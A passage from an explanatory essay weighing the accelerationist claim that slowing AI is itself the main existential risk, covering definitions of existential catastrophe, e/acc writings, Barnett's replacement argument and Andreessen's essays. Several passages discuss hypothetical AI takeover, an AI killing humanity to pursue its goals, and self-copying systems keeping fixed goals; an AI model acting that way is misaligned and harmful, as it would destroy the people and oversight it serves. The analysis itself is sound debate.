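# The accelerationist claim that AI caution is itself the main existential risk

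## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

The accelerationist claim is that slowing or regulating artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity's future more than AI itself does. Its supporters include some investors, company leaders and governments, as well as effective accelerationists, members of a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Many AI safety researchers and effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) reject the claim because they fear that an advanced system with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity.

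The strong form of the claim is that caution about AI is the main existential risk. Philosophers use "existential risk" as a technical term with a narrow meaning.

### Existential risk and its four classes

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while the genocide of one people is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a global recession, a temporary global dark age, and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years because humanity could eventually recover from each of them. He added that an endurable disaster may still be very serious.

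Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines existential risks more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He too excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be, because they fall short of permanent destruction. Potential means the best futures that remain open to humanity or its successors. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord explaining that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of other animals or of whatever comes after *Homo sapiens*. This matters in a dispute about AI because effective accelerationists count conscious machines among the life whose future they want to secure. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a philosophical survey of rival definitions, Hilary Greaves argues that the replacement of humans by another kind of being,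 including AI, need not be a catastrophe if the new beings have the intelligence and the capacity for feeling that make human lives matter.

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes in 2002. In 2013 he gave the classes plainer names and described them in terms of technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable levels.

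| Class | Name in 2002 | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out early | Someone releases an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills |
| Permanent stagnation | Crunch | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A religious or ecological movement takes over the world, halts progress and uses surveillance to keep power for good |
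| Flawed realization | Shriek | Humanity reaches maturity but gains only a sliver of the good it could have had | The few people who control the first superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) impose their own peculiar values on everyone |
| Subsequent ruination | Whimper | A mature civilization starts well and later loses what made it valuable | Competition favours beings that only work and multiply, until nothing that people value is left |

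Nobody has to die in a permanent stagnation, and this is why the definition leaves room to call a future without AI a catastrophe. Bostrom drew a similar consequence himself. Under his definition, a failure to develop technological civilization would already be an existential disaster, so a humanity without technology would have no chance at all of avoiding one. The accelerationist needs one further premise, that humanity cannot reach technological maturity without advanced AI. If that is true, then relinquishment, which means never building advanced AI, belongs in the same class as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. (Philosophers have set out the argument step by step, and its premises are open to dispute.)

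The conclusion applies only if nobody ever builds advanced AI, not if it is merely delayed, for example from 2030 to 2060.

In practice, though, people can seldom tell in advance whether a loss will be permanent. Greaves takes the example of a totalitarian regime that uses AI to seize the whole world. An observer shortly afterwards might be nearly sure that the regime will last for ever, but there remains some chance that it falls. If only the actual loss counts, nobody can yet say for certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore explores a definition in terms of expected value, the average of the possible outcomes with each weighted by its probability. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

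E(V) − E(V if C) > α × (E(V) − E(V if X))

where V is value, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do for α and that 50% would also be reasonable. In words, an event qualifies if it destroys most of what extinction would destroy, as best one can judge beforehand.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ban on AI has a 5% chance of lasting forever, that a permanent ban would destroy 90% of the value of humanity's future, and that the ban has no other effects. The expected loss is then 4.5%, far below even the lower threshold. Imposing the ban would therefore not be an existential catastrophe, but it would carry a 5% existential risk, which is a serious objection to any policy. An accelerationist can therefore accept that delay differs from relinquishment and still ask how likely delay is to become relinquishment.

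We can't answer that question by looking at what people call a restriction. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has used AI to make its rule permanent, but its subjects still hope to overthrow it. Intuitively, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when the subjects learn that their hope is false. Likewise, a moratorium on AI could be temporary on paper but run by institutions that will never let it end, or "permanent" on paper but collapse after ten years.

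### The four claims

Accelerationists who call caution dangerous may have any of four harms in mind, only some of which could be existential.

The lives-lost claim is that slowing AI kills people whom earlier AI would have saved, for instance by speeding up the search for cures. If this is true, delay does harm, perhaps enormous harm. But the people who survive the delay can still build advanced AI, and humanity's long-term potential is unchanged. Bostrom did consider a way that such deaths could amount to an existential catastrophe. If a good future must include as many as possible of the people alive today, then a smooth transition to an advanced civilization eighty years from now would count as a failure, because it would come too late for nearly all of them, barring great advances in life extension or wide use of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). He called this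 "if" a loaded one and did not try to settle it.

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. An accelerationist who takes the person-affecting view can make the lives-lost claim at full strength, but can no longer count the vast future populations that make stagnation look so terrible. Greaves notes that on person-affecting views it is less clear that even early extinction would be enormously bad. Bostrom's example involved a wait of eighty years, far longer than a six-month pause.

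The background-risk claim is that slowing AI leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that AI could remove. The catastrophe would be a plague or a nuclear war, and caution about AI would be one reason humanity was still vulnerable to it. Bostrom made a version of this argument long before effective accelerationism existed. He thought people would inevitably have to face the dangers of superintelligence, and that getting it early was desirable because it would help with other risks. His main example was nanotechnology. He feared a period when someone could build tiny self-replicating machines that destroy the biosphere and no one yet had a defence against them, and he expected a superintelligence to shorten that period. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first.

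The risk a delay adds in this way depends on its length and on the background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from sources other than the launch of advanced AI. If that chance were one in a thousand and AI would eliminate it, a ten-year delay would add about 1 percentage point to the total risk and a six-month delay about 0.05. If AI made some of those dangers worse, for example by helping people design viruses, the benefit of moving faster would shrink or disappear.

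The stagnation claim is that caution will end progress for good. Of the four claims, it fits the definition most directly but carries the heaviest burden of proof, because it predicts that temporary restraint will become permanent. Bostrom described two ways this could happen. A world government hostile to technology might use advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Progress might also stop without such a government, as it did for long periods in many places in the past, so he thought economic and technological growth less inevitable than it looks. But in the same paper he judged it probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. If he was right, an AI ban is more likely to be evaded than to last forever, which is a reason to doubt the stagnation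 claim and also a problem for people who want a ban.

The last claim, the domination claim, is that caution will hand lasting power to a rival state or a world government. Like Bostrom's ten-year empire, a setback in the balance of power does not meet the definition, however bad it may be for the losing side. Domination would be existential only if the winner could hold power indefinitely and would waste most of what humanity could have achieved. That is conceivable, and Greaves counts permanent totalitarian control through advanced technology among the standard examples of existential catastrophe. But such control could also arise without caution. In Bostrom's account, a small group gets it by controlling the first superintelligence, and that group could just as well be the winner of a race at full speed as the beneficiary of someone else's caution.

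### From a safety test to relinquishment

"Slowing AI" can mean very different things. At the mild end, a developer tests a system before release and holds it back if it fails. A pause of months stops some activity, such as training the most capable models, while people look for faults or build safeguards. A slowdown of years lets the work continue at a lower pace, perhaps through licences or limits on computing power. A ban with a stated end condition stops the work until that condition is met, for example until researchers can demonstrate that they control the systems they build. Relinquishment means giving up the work without setting any condition for resuming it.

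Every option on this scale short of relinquishment is a delay, because people could still build advanced AI later. Bostrom himself proposed this kind of restraint for nanotechnology. He argued that regulation would have to limit the use of assemblers, machines that build objects atom by atom, "temporarily but effectively" until reliable defences existed, but need not ban them. He also recommended slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. Such a policy could hold back one branch of AI research and fund another, so describing it simply as for or against progress would make little sense.

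Accelerationists could reasonably reply that a strict worldwide restraint might need some of the machinery that could make it permanent. Bostrom's temporary limits required thorough monitoring of everyone and, as a last resort, force against countries that refused to join. Surveillance also keeps his stagnant world government in power, and officials who run such machinery may come to like it. A ban's end condition can also be so demanding that nobody will ever meet it, and the ban then amounts to relinquishment, whatever its drafters intended. On this reasoning, the chance that restraint becomes permanent is close to nil for a safety test and rises along the scale. An argument that works against an indefinite global ban may therefore have no force against a three-month pause at one company.

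### What "main" adds

Caution is *the main* existential risk only if the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, by whatever route, is greater than the transition risk, which is the one-off chance of catastrophe when advanced AI is launched. Taken literally, the claim also means that caution is a greater risk than nuclear war or engineered disease.

An accelerationist doesn't need to show this much to oppose a particular policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the transition risk is 10% and a five-year slowdown would cut it to 7%. If the slowdown added one percentage point of risk through longer exposure, stagnation and domination combined, it would make humanity safer overall. If it added four points, it would be a bad policy and accelerationists would be right to fight it, but AI would still be the greater danger, at 7% compared with 4% from the slowdown.

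The comparison changes if the transition risk is almost zero, as many effective accelerationists believe. Even a very small danger from caution could then be the larger of the two. Much of the disagreement over whether caution is the main risk may therefore be about how dangerous AI is, which evidence about the harms of regulation would not settle.

In 2002, Bostrom judged a crunch, the class that includes halted progress, much less probable than a bang, and advised readers to keep the possibility in mind without letting it dominate their thinking. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth on his list of possible bangs, which he had tried to order by probability. These estimates were subjective and are now more than twenty years old. He added that a substantial slowing of technological and economic development would be a reason to look at crunches more closely. An accelerationist could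 say that this condition now applies, since people are proposing to slow AI on purpose. It would apply more clearly to a worldwide ban lasting decades than to a pause of a few months in one technology.

Published statements can show who makes which of the four claims. Philosophical arguments and mathematical models can show what follows from a claim, given its assumptions about value and probability. Historical cases of restraint and the AI pauses of 2023 to 2026 provide evidence about whether restrictions tend to end, but they can't prove that the next one will, however many have ended before.

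## What effective accelerationists wrote about growth and survival

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, formed on Twitter and in email newsletters in the spring of 2022. Four pseudonymous writers published its first newsletter that May. *Tech Strikes Back*, an article in The New Atlantis, reports that one of them, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in a tweet he later admitted was something of a joke. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded a computer hardware company, Extropic. His co-founder in the movement, who writes as bayeslord, stayed anonymous.

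The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is a jab at effective altruism and a reference to accelerationism, an older body of thought associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who described capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society. Jezos credits Land in a footnote for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Some older accelerationists rejected the newcomers. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post by one of them, dismisses e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism". Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had told the blogger that technological optimism was the core of e/acc, and had described himself as a centrist and a moderate Democrat.

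Tan and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who later published his own manifesto, both put "e/acc" in their public profiles in 2023. After Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of deregulation, and Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name. The movement has no formal organization, so its size in 2026 is hard to judge. Its case against slowing AI probably now reaches more people through investors, companies and officials than through the accounts that started it.

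### The argument in the founding notes

In July 2022, Jezos set out the movement's theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that runs from the origin of life to the regulation of AI.

The list starts with dissipative adaptation, an idea of the physicist Jeremy England. Matter driven by an outside source of energy may rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. Jezos concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work) and converts it to entropy (a measure of disorder, which rises as energy spreads out). Living things do this, and do it faster as they multiply, so he treats reproduction and evolution as consequences of the same principle.

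Jezos describes intelligence as a faster form of this adaptation, which lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources. He calls companies and states "meta-organisms" that also compete for resources. He considers capitalism a form of intelligence too, because in his view markets tend to direct resources to the organizations most useful to civilization as a whole.

Jezos's policy argument depends on variety. He cites his version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, in which a population's average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. Applied to technology, this means a society that permits many experiments will adapt faster than one that permits few. Regulation reduces the number of experiments, so he expects it to slow progress.

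He also gives several reasons to expect central control to fail. Regulators use simple models of a society that is chaotic, so small forecasting errors soon become large ones. They never have complete information, because it degrades on its way up a hierarchy. Even a government that watched everything would have to simplify what it saw into models that people can understand. And a few corrupt officials at the top can ruin the whole system. Verdon developed this last point in a December 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Engineers protect the information in a quantum computer by spreading it across many components, so that damage to one does not destroy it, and he wanted to spread power over AI in the same way.

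The notes warn against trying to keep humanity in its current state, "in a static equilibrium", which Jezos calls "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

In Jezos's account, civilization's growth would fail. AI safety researchers worry most about everyone alive dying, while Jezos wants to preserve something more general, the "very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself". He thinks it can last only if it keeps finding new energy, and since most free energy lies beyond the solar system, life must eventually spread there. By this standard, humanity would be failing if it lived happily on Earth for a million years without growing, but might be succeeding if it gave way to a much larger civilization of machines.

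Verdon told Fridman that he would measure progress by energy. One of the movement's goals is to climb the Kardashev scale, on which a Type I civilization uses as much power as reaches Earth in sunlight and a Type II civilization uses the Sun's entire output. He prefers this measure to happiness, which effective altruists try to increase, because energy is objective and, in his view, hard to game. But a data centre that used all its power on worthless calculations would also count as progress by this measure.

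Also, few advocates of caution want a "static equilibrium". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would have left medicine, energy and most of the software industry free to change.

### Whether they call caution an existential risk

The phrase "existential risk" does not appear in the founding notes. The founders come closest in their slogans, which are versions of the stagnation claim. The New Atlantis reports that Jezos said "degrowth is death", and Verdon told Fridman that the options for conscious life are "to grow or die". He added that fear is probably "the civilization killer".

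When Fridman asked Verdon for the probability that AI kills all or most humans, Verdon declined to give one. He said that "one of the biggest existential risks" would be the concentration of AI in very few hands, especially if large companies joined forces with the government. He called the resulting dictatorship "the darkest timeline" and judged it much more likely than the disasters that AI safety researchers describe. He also called safety "the perfect cover" for centralizing power. This is the domination claim, in which caution is one route to such a dictatorship.

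Commentators have put the claim more starkly than the founders. Mindplex's *At All Costs* (2024), a magazine commentary, says that adherents want society to adopt e/acc to save itself from "untimely oblivion". *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, a Techdirt article that Andrew Pam reposted in 2025, says the movement presents a choice between accelerating and dying. One can fairly infer from the founders' words that they regard caution as an existential danger, but this inference combines two warnings they gave separately. They don't rank caution itself above every other risk in either the notes or the interview.

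The other two claims hardly appear. Verdon said that greater capabilities would make humanity "robust against whatever the universe throws at us", which is a loose form of the background-risk claim. He would be an odd spokesman for the lives-lost claim, since he told Fridman "I am for death", on the ground that people, companies and empires must make way for new ones. (He did want people to live longer.)

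In the interview, Verdon said that the alternative to accelerating was to give up technology and go back to the forest. A few minutes later, he said humanity would either build advanced AI or face a "hard cutoff" and never build it. Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground between a cutoff and full speed. Verdon replied that the market would supply the caution, because companies and consumers don't put money into things that harm them. He did not discuss a temporary slowdown, which would delay advanced AI without abandoning it.

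He did suggest one way a slowdown could become permanent. He said that however safe a system is, somebody can always ask for another decimal place of safety, and that each request justifies more surveillance and control. A developer can meet a fixed safety threshold but not a demand for perfect safety. Aviation regulators, for instance, allow aircraft to fly if catastrophic system failures are rarer than about one in a billion flight hours.

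The founders sometimes took a milder position. Bayeslord wrote that "reliability engineering is valuable work" and complained about people who said that e/acc opposed research on alignment (making AI do what people intend). Verdon thought that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expected independent auditors to appear without any law requiring them. He said that the best balance between order and disorder lies in the middle. He also said he had started the movement to push against a culture that had moved too far towards constraint.

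### What the thermodynamics shows

Jezos says that dissipative adaptation derives from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem has that name. The physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks proved separate but closely related results in the late 1990s, and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem is older than either.

The Crooks relation concerns a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. If A and B are two detailed states of the system, then

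P(A → B) / P(B* → A*) = exp(ΔS)

The left side compares the probability of going from A to B in a given time with the probability of the exact reverse, in which every velocity and any outside push runs backwards (the stars mark the reversed states). ΔS is the entropy that the forward process adds to the surroundings, in suitable units. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that tests the e/acc reading of England's work, illustrates this with a billiard table. Balls roll across the cloth, warm it slightly by friction and stop. For the reverse to happen, the atoms in the cloth would have to return the heat by pushing each ball in exactly the right direction. That is possible in principle, but too improbable to be worth considering.

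The Jarzynski equality concerns the work, W, that someone does on a system that starts in equilibrium at temperature T:

average of exp(−W/T) = exp(−ΔF/T)

ΔF is the difference in free energy between equilibrium under the starting conditions and equilibrium under the final ones. The average runs over many repetitions, and the equality holds even if each repetition is fast and violent. Experimenters have repeatedly pulled an RNA molecule apart and used the equality to measure how strongly the molecule holds its folded shape.

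Neither equation determines how fast anything happens. The Crooks relation gives a ratio, and two processes can share the same ratio even if one takes a second and the other a billion years. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to observe. Someone who knew everything about the entropy of computer chips still could not deduce whether advanced AI will arrive in 2030 or 2060, let alone which date would be better.

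The equations don't fix a direction for society either. England used the Crooks relation to compare two possible outcomes, B and C, that start from the same state A. If each route always produces the same amount of entropy, the comparison is

P(A → B) / P(A → C) = [P(B* → A*) / P(C* → A*)] × exp(ΔS_B − ΔS_C)

Suppose the route to B produces five more units of entropy than the route to C, which multiplies the odds in B's favour by about 150. If the reverse of the route to B is a thousand times less likely than the reverse of the route to C, C is still nearly seven times as likely as B. England's full equation, for outcomes that many microscopic arrangements can produce, has four terms.

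| What differs between the outcomes | Outcome the term favours | Does the term favour life? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from thermal equilibrium | The one closer to equilibrium | Usually not, since organisms stay far from equilibrium and rot when they die |
| Ease of running the process backwards | The one that reverts more easily | Usually not, since complex organisms take many steps to build |
| Average work dissipated as heat along the way | The one with more dissipation | Yes, if organisms capture energy that would otherwise pass by |
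| Consistency of that dissipation from path to path | The one with more consistent dissipation | It depends on the details |

Jezos relies on the term for average dissipation. The essay accepts England's mathematics but points out that this term often does not favour life. Sunlight turns into heat at about the same rate whether it strikes a tree or bare soil. Lifeless Mercury is smaller than Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total. The equation also requires an outside source of energy. Earth has the Sun, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source, so Jezos cannot use the equation to work out what the universe favours.

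An accelerationist could reply that a civilization that surrounded the Sun with collectors would catch light that now escapes into space, and so would dissipate far more than a dead solar system does. This is true, and on that scale the dissipation term does favour technology. But nobody can calculate the other terms for a solar system, and a state that the equation favours in the very long run may be unreachable in the time available. Dissipation is also a poor guide to what is worth having, since a nuclear war dissipates a great deal of energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* shows with a rough calculation that dropping a supply of nutrients into a black hole would produce more entropy than feeding it to bacteria.

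The essay is a forum post and, unlike England's paper, was not peer reviewed. But its central objection follows from England's equation and doesn't depend on the rough estimates.

### What Fisher's theorem assumes

The simplest version of Fisher's theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose that type i makes up a share p_i of a population and grows at a constant rate r_i, and that r̄ is the average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average gain share, at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄). The average therefore rises at the rate

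dr̄/dt = Σ p_i r_i (r_i − r̄) = Var(r)

which is the variance of the growth rates. If half of an economy consists of firms that grow by 2% a year and half of firms that grow by 6%, the average starts at 4% and rises by 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster firms take over. If every firm grew by 4%, selection would have nothing to work on.

Jezos is right that variety matters in this model, but the proof assumes that each type's growth rate stays constant whatever happens around it. Fisher's own theorem covers only inherited differences, and only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes. If the environment gets worse, average fitness can fall while the theorem remains true. Fitness here also means only reproductive success, so a firm that grows by poisoning a river counts as fit.

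Fisher's theorem also describes a population of many members, in which the failures disappear and the successes spread. Restaurants and most software fit this description, because a bad product ruins its maker and competitors learn from it. But if one laboratory's failed experiment could kill everyone, no one would survive to copy the careful laboratories, and more variety would make a fatal experiment more likely. The argument for variance is therefore much stronger for technologies whose failures stay local than for the kind of AI that safety researchers fear. Verdon would answer that AI failures will stay local too. He wants many companies and open-source developers to have systems of similar strength, so that no single system can dominate the rest. His prediction may be right, but the theorem doesn't support it.

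Jezos's doubts about central control deserve more weight. Economists have long argued, with plenty of historical examples, that planners cannot gather the scattered knowledge that markets use. But this argument works best against attempts to manage an economy in detail. A rule against releasing a model that fails a particular safety test requires much less foresight. Verdon's appeal to chaos also counts against his own optimism. He refused to estimate the probability of disaster because society is too chaotic to predict, but he told Fridman that, according to the laws of physics, the future will be "better and grander statistically".

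### From what the universe favours to what people should do

Even if the physics were sound and the universe did favour expanding, energy-hungry civilizations, it would not follow that people ought to help. High infant mortality was long natural, and people were right to fight it. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the founding notes, with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil.

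Verdon said that thermodynamics is like gravity, in that people can choose whether to believe in it but don't necessarily get to choose whether to obey it. If the comparison is exact, though, the movement is unnecessary, because gravity works without anyone campaigning for it. If people can slow AI enough for Verdon to worry about it, then they still have a choice despite the tendency he describes, and they need a reason to choose his side.

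His better answer is that the law is statistical and that those who resist it lose out. He argues that whatever grows fastest will fill the future, so people can either "join the acceleration" or "get left behind". That gives anyone who wants to survive and have influence a practical reason to speed up, but the reason now depends on competition rather than thermodynamics. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, but if all the leading developers slow down together, none of them loses its place. Whether they could keep such an agreement is a political question. A winning strategy can also have bad results, as successful dictatorships show.

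Verdon also believes that pessimism is "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in doom makes it more likely. If he is right, ideas and choices have a good deal of influence over where civilization goes, and the laws of physics determine less than the founding notes suggest. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White calls both e/acc and effective altruism a thin philosophical veneer on the technology industry's old impulses. She may be right about the motives, but one can defend rapid progress without this physics, for instance by pointing to the people it would help.

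### Successors to humanity

The founding notes profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning the flesh and blood that intelligence has so far run on. Jezos gives a practical reason for this. Human bodies are badly suited to interstellar travel, so consciousness will have to move to other materials to reach the stars. He also thinks it is parochial to treat the human form as the natural home of intelligence, like the old belief that Earth was at the centre of the universe. He says humans would never have existed if earlier species had been able to prevent new ones from branching off.

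By the time of the Fridman interview, Verdon had become more reassuring. He thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside machines that are not based on biology. Fridman raised the worry of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who also sees AI development as an evolutionary process but expects natural selection to favour AI over humans. Verdon replied that people do the selecting, because they pay only for AI that is useful to them. He compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs. The comparison holds as long as humans control the money and the machines. If AI systems came to run most companies and trade mainly with one another, their survival would depend much less on being useful to humans.

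Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has made a more careful argument about AI successors that doesn't rely on thermodynamics. He challenges Bostrom's argument that preventing human extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because extinction would also prevent the existence of all the people who might live in the distant future. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that wipes out complex life. But he argues that an AI system that destroyed humanity would survive and presumably build its own civilization, which might spread through space as a human one might have. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. He thinks it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not an astronomical loss, since intelligence from Earth would still fill the universe.

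If he is right, the danger of an AI takeover and the benefits of AI fall on the same group of people, and one can weigh them against each other. Barnett adds that the two rise together, because an AI capable of inventing a technology that kills everyone could also use its abilities to cure ageing. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in the meantime. (At the current rate of roughly 60 million deaths a year, from all causes, the number would be closer to 600 million.)

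A common reply is that the successors might not be conscious. Bostrom described such a world as "a Disneyland without children", full of technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them. Jezos dismisses the worry, arguing that unconscious "zombie" intelligence would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. He gives no evidence for this, and earlier in the same notes he simply assumes that consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough. Barnett thinks the objection assumes, without justification, that biological matter has a special quality that computers can never reproduce. But one can doubt that a particular AI system is conscious without believing that no machine could be.

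Even moderate doubt about the value of an AI civilization greatly increases the expected loss from a takeover. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI civilization would be worth as much as a human one, and a 70% chance that it would be worth nothing. The expected loss from a takeover would then be 70% of the loss from extinction. That would count as an existential catastrophe under the looser 50% threshold of Greaves's proposed test, but not under the stricter 90% threshold. Anyone confident that replacement would not be an astronomical loss therefore needs to be fairly confident that machines would be conscious.

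Another reply concerns what the successors would want. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that the best self-replicator might be a "mindless paperclipper", the standard example of an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Such a system could be extremely capable and spread across the galaxy without creating anything that people would recognize as good. Killing eight billion people to get its way would also be a worrying sign of what kind of successor an AI would be. Greaves's suggestion that replacement need not be a catastrophe applies most naturally to a gentler succession, in which humans willingly hand over to beings whose lives are worth living.

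Barnett also argues that anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the distant future must show that the delay would put the world on a lastingly better path, instead of postponing a transition to AI control that will happen anyway. He thinks nobody can predict effects on that scale. Advocates of caution can answer that the effects of an AI takeover might last, because systems that copy themselves and never age could keep the same goals indefinitely. If so, a few years spent giving the first such systems better goals could make a permanent difference. Barnett doubts that the extra years would help. He points out that cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. He expects the same of AI, though this method depends on people surviving the early accidents.

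Barnett's scepticism about predicting the distant future also creates a problem for other accelerationists. If nobody can foresee a policy's effects over billions of years, nobody can know that ten years of caution would deprive humanity of its long-term potential. Barnett bases his own case on how people alive today would gain from faster medical progress and greater prosperity, so he makes the lives-lost claim but not the stagnation claim.

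## What investors and company leaders have said about slowing AI

Some of the people who took up the case against slowing AI had far more money and political access than the founders of effective accelerationism. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs a venture capital firm with Ben Horowitz, wrote the two best-known statements of the case. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, argued it in religious terms. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, complained about the effects of warnings about AI's dangers.

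### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). A week earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin reported in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023).

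In the essay he calls the development of AI "a moral obligation". He rejects the claims that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, cause mass unemployment or make inequality much worse, but he accepts that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI to defend against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and he expects the result to be "much safer than the world we live in today".

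This is roughly a background-risk claim, but he admits that AI will increase some of the dangers he wants it to remove. The argument therefore works only if AI helps defenders more than it helps attackers. That may be true of software, where a company can fix a flaw within hours of finding it. It is less obvious for a new virus, which could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine.

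Near the end, Andreessen says "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. He repeated the claim about dominance in a June 2025 interview reported in Awesome Capital's *Andreessen 'Cold War' Warn* (2025), where he called the contest a "two-horse race" like the Cold War. Chinese dominance would have to last forever to count as an existential catastrophe, and he does not argue that it would. He ranks it above extinction by AI because he thinks AI cannot cause extinction.

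In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that it matters a great deal which country gets powerful AI first. But he judges the effect of safety measures on the race "too small to matter", so small that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt. For instance, a rule that made laboratories guard their models against theft might help the United States keep its lead. His argument works for testing and security rules but would not work for a five-year halt that only American companies observed.

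The second essay, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, appeared on 16 October 2023. It is a long series of short statements, most of which begin "We believe". It ends with a list of "patron saints", the first two of whom are listed by their online names, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Andreessen also borrows Nick Land's picture of technology and markets as a single self-reinforcing machine, but he disagrees with Jezos about who the machine is for. Jezos professes no particular allegiance to biological life, whereas Andreessen writes that "all the machines work for us" and hopes for a population of 50 billion people or more.

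He writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, which leaves technology as the only source that never runs out. Without growth, he expects people to fight over a fixed stock of wealth, leading to decay, collapse and "ultimately death".

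This is the stagnation claim, although Andreessen makes it about technology in general. It applies to AI only if growth depends on AI, and to a pause only if the pause would end growth rather than slow it. The economies of Europe and North America grew for two centuries without advanced AI. If annual growth fell from 3% to 2% during a five-year slowdown, output at the end would be about 5% lower than without the slowdown, but still about 10% higher than at the start.

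Stagnation does not always end in death. According to one of the quotations that open the manifesto, humans were foragers for the first 290,000 of their 300,000 years. They survived with almost no growth, though mostly in great poverty. An accelerationist can answer that foragers had no nuclear weapons, and that a modern society fighting over a fixed stock of wealth could destroy itself. This is a serious worry if stagnation lasts for generations.

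Andreessen also says his enemies "are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He says a campaign of demoralization has run for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He criticizes the precautionary principle most harshly, saying it would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire and blaming it for the failure to build more nuclear power.

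The strongest version of the precautionary principle forbids anyone to introduce a technology without first proving it harmless, and Andreessen is right that fire would have failed that test. Governments adopted a much weaker version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under that version, governments can weigh a precaution's drawbacks, including the growth it might prevent.

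Someone who says that society must not slow AI because slowing it might lead to irreversible collapse is using an unproven catastrophe to justify restricting what people may do. If Andreessen demands testable evidence before anyone restrains AI, he should provide the same kind of evidence for his prediction that restraint leads to death.

His two essays are also hard to reconcile. In June he said that AI was made of mathematics and code, that it would be everywhere "like air", and that stopping it would take a world government in control of every computer. If so, caution is unlikely to deprive humanity of AI permanently. He could reply that caution would fail worldwide but succeed in the West, which would give China the lead. That reply is consistent, but he would be replacing the stagnation claim with the domination claim.

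### The "murder" argument

The manifesto's most quoted line is about medicine. Andreessen says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented, if nobody had stopped it from being built, are "a form of murder". 404 Media read this as an attack on regulation, while Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) read it as an attack on pauses. "Deceleration" covers both, as well as a company's own decision to wait.

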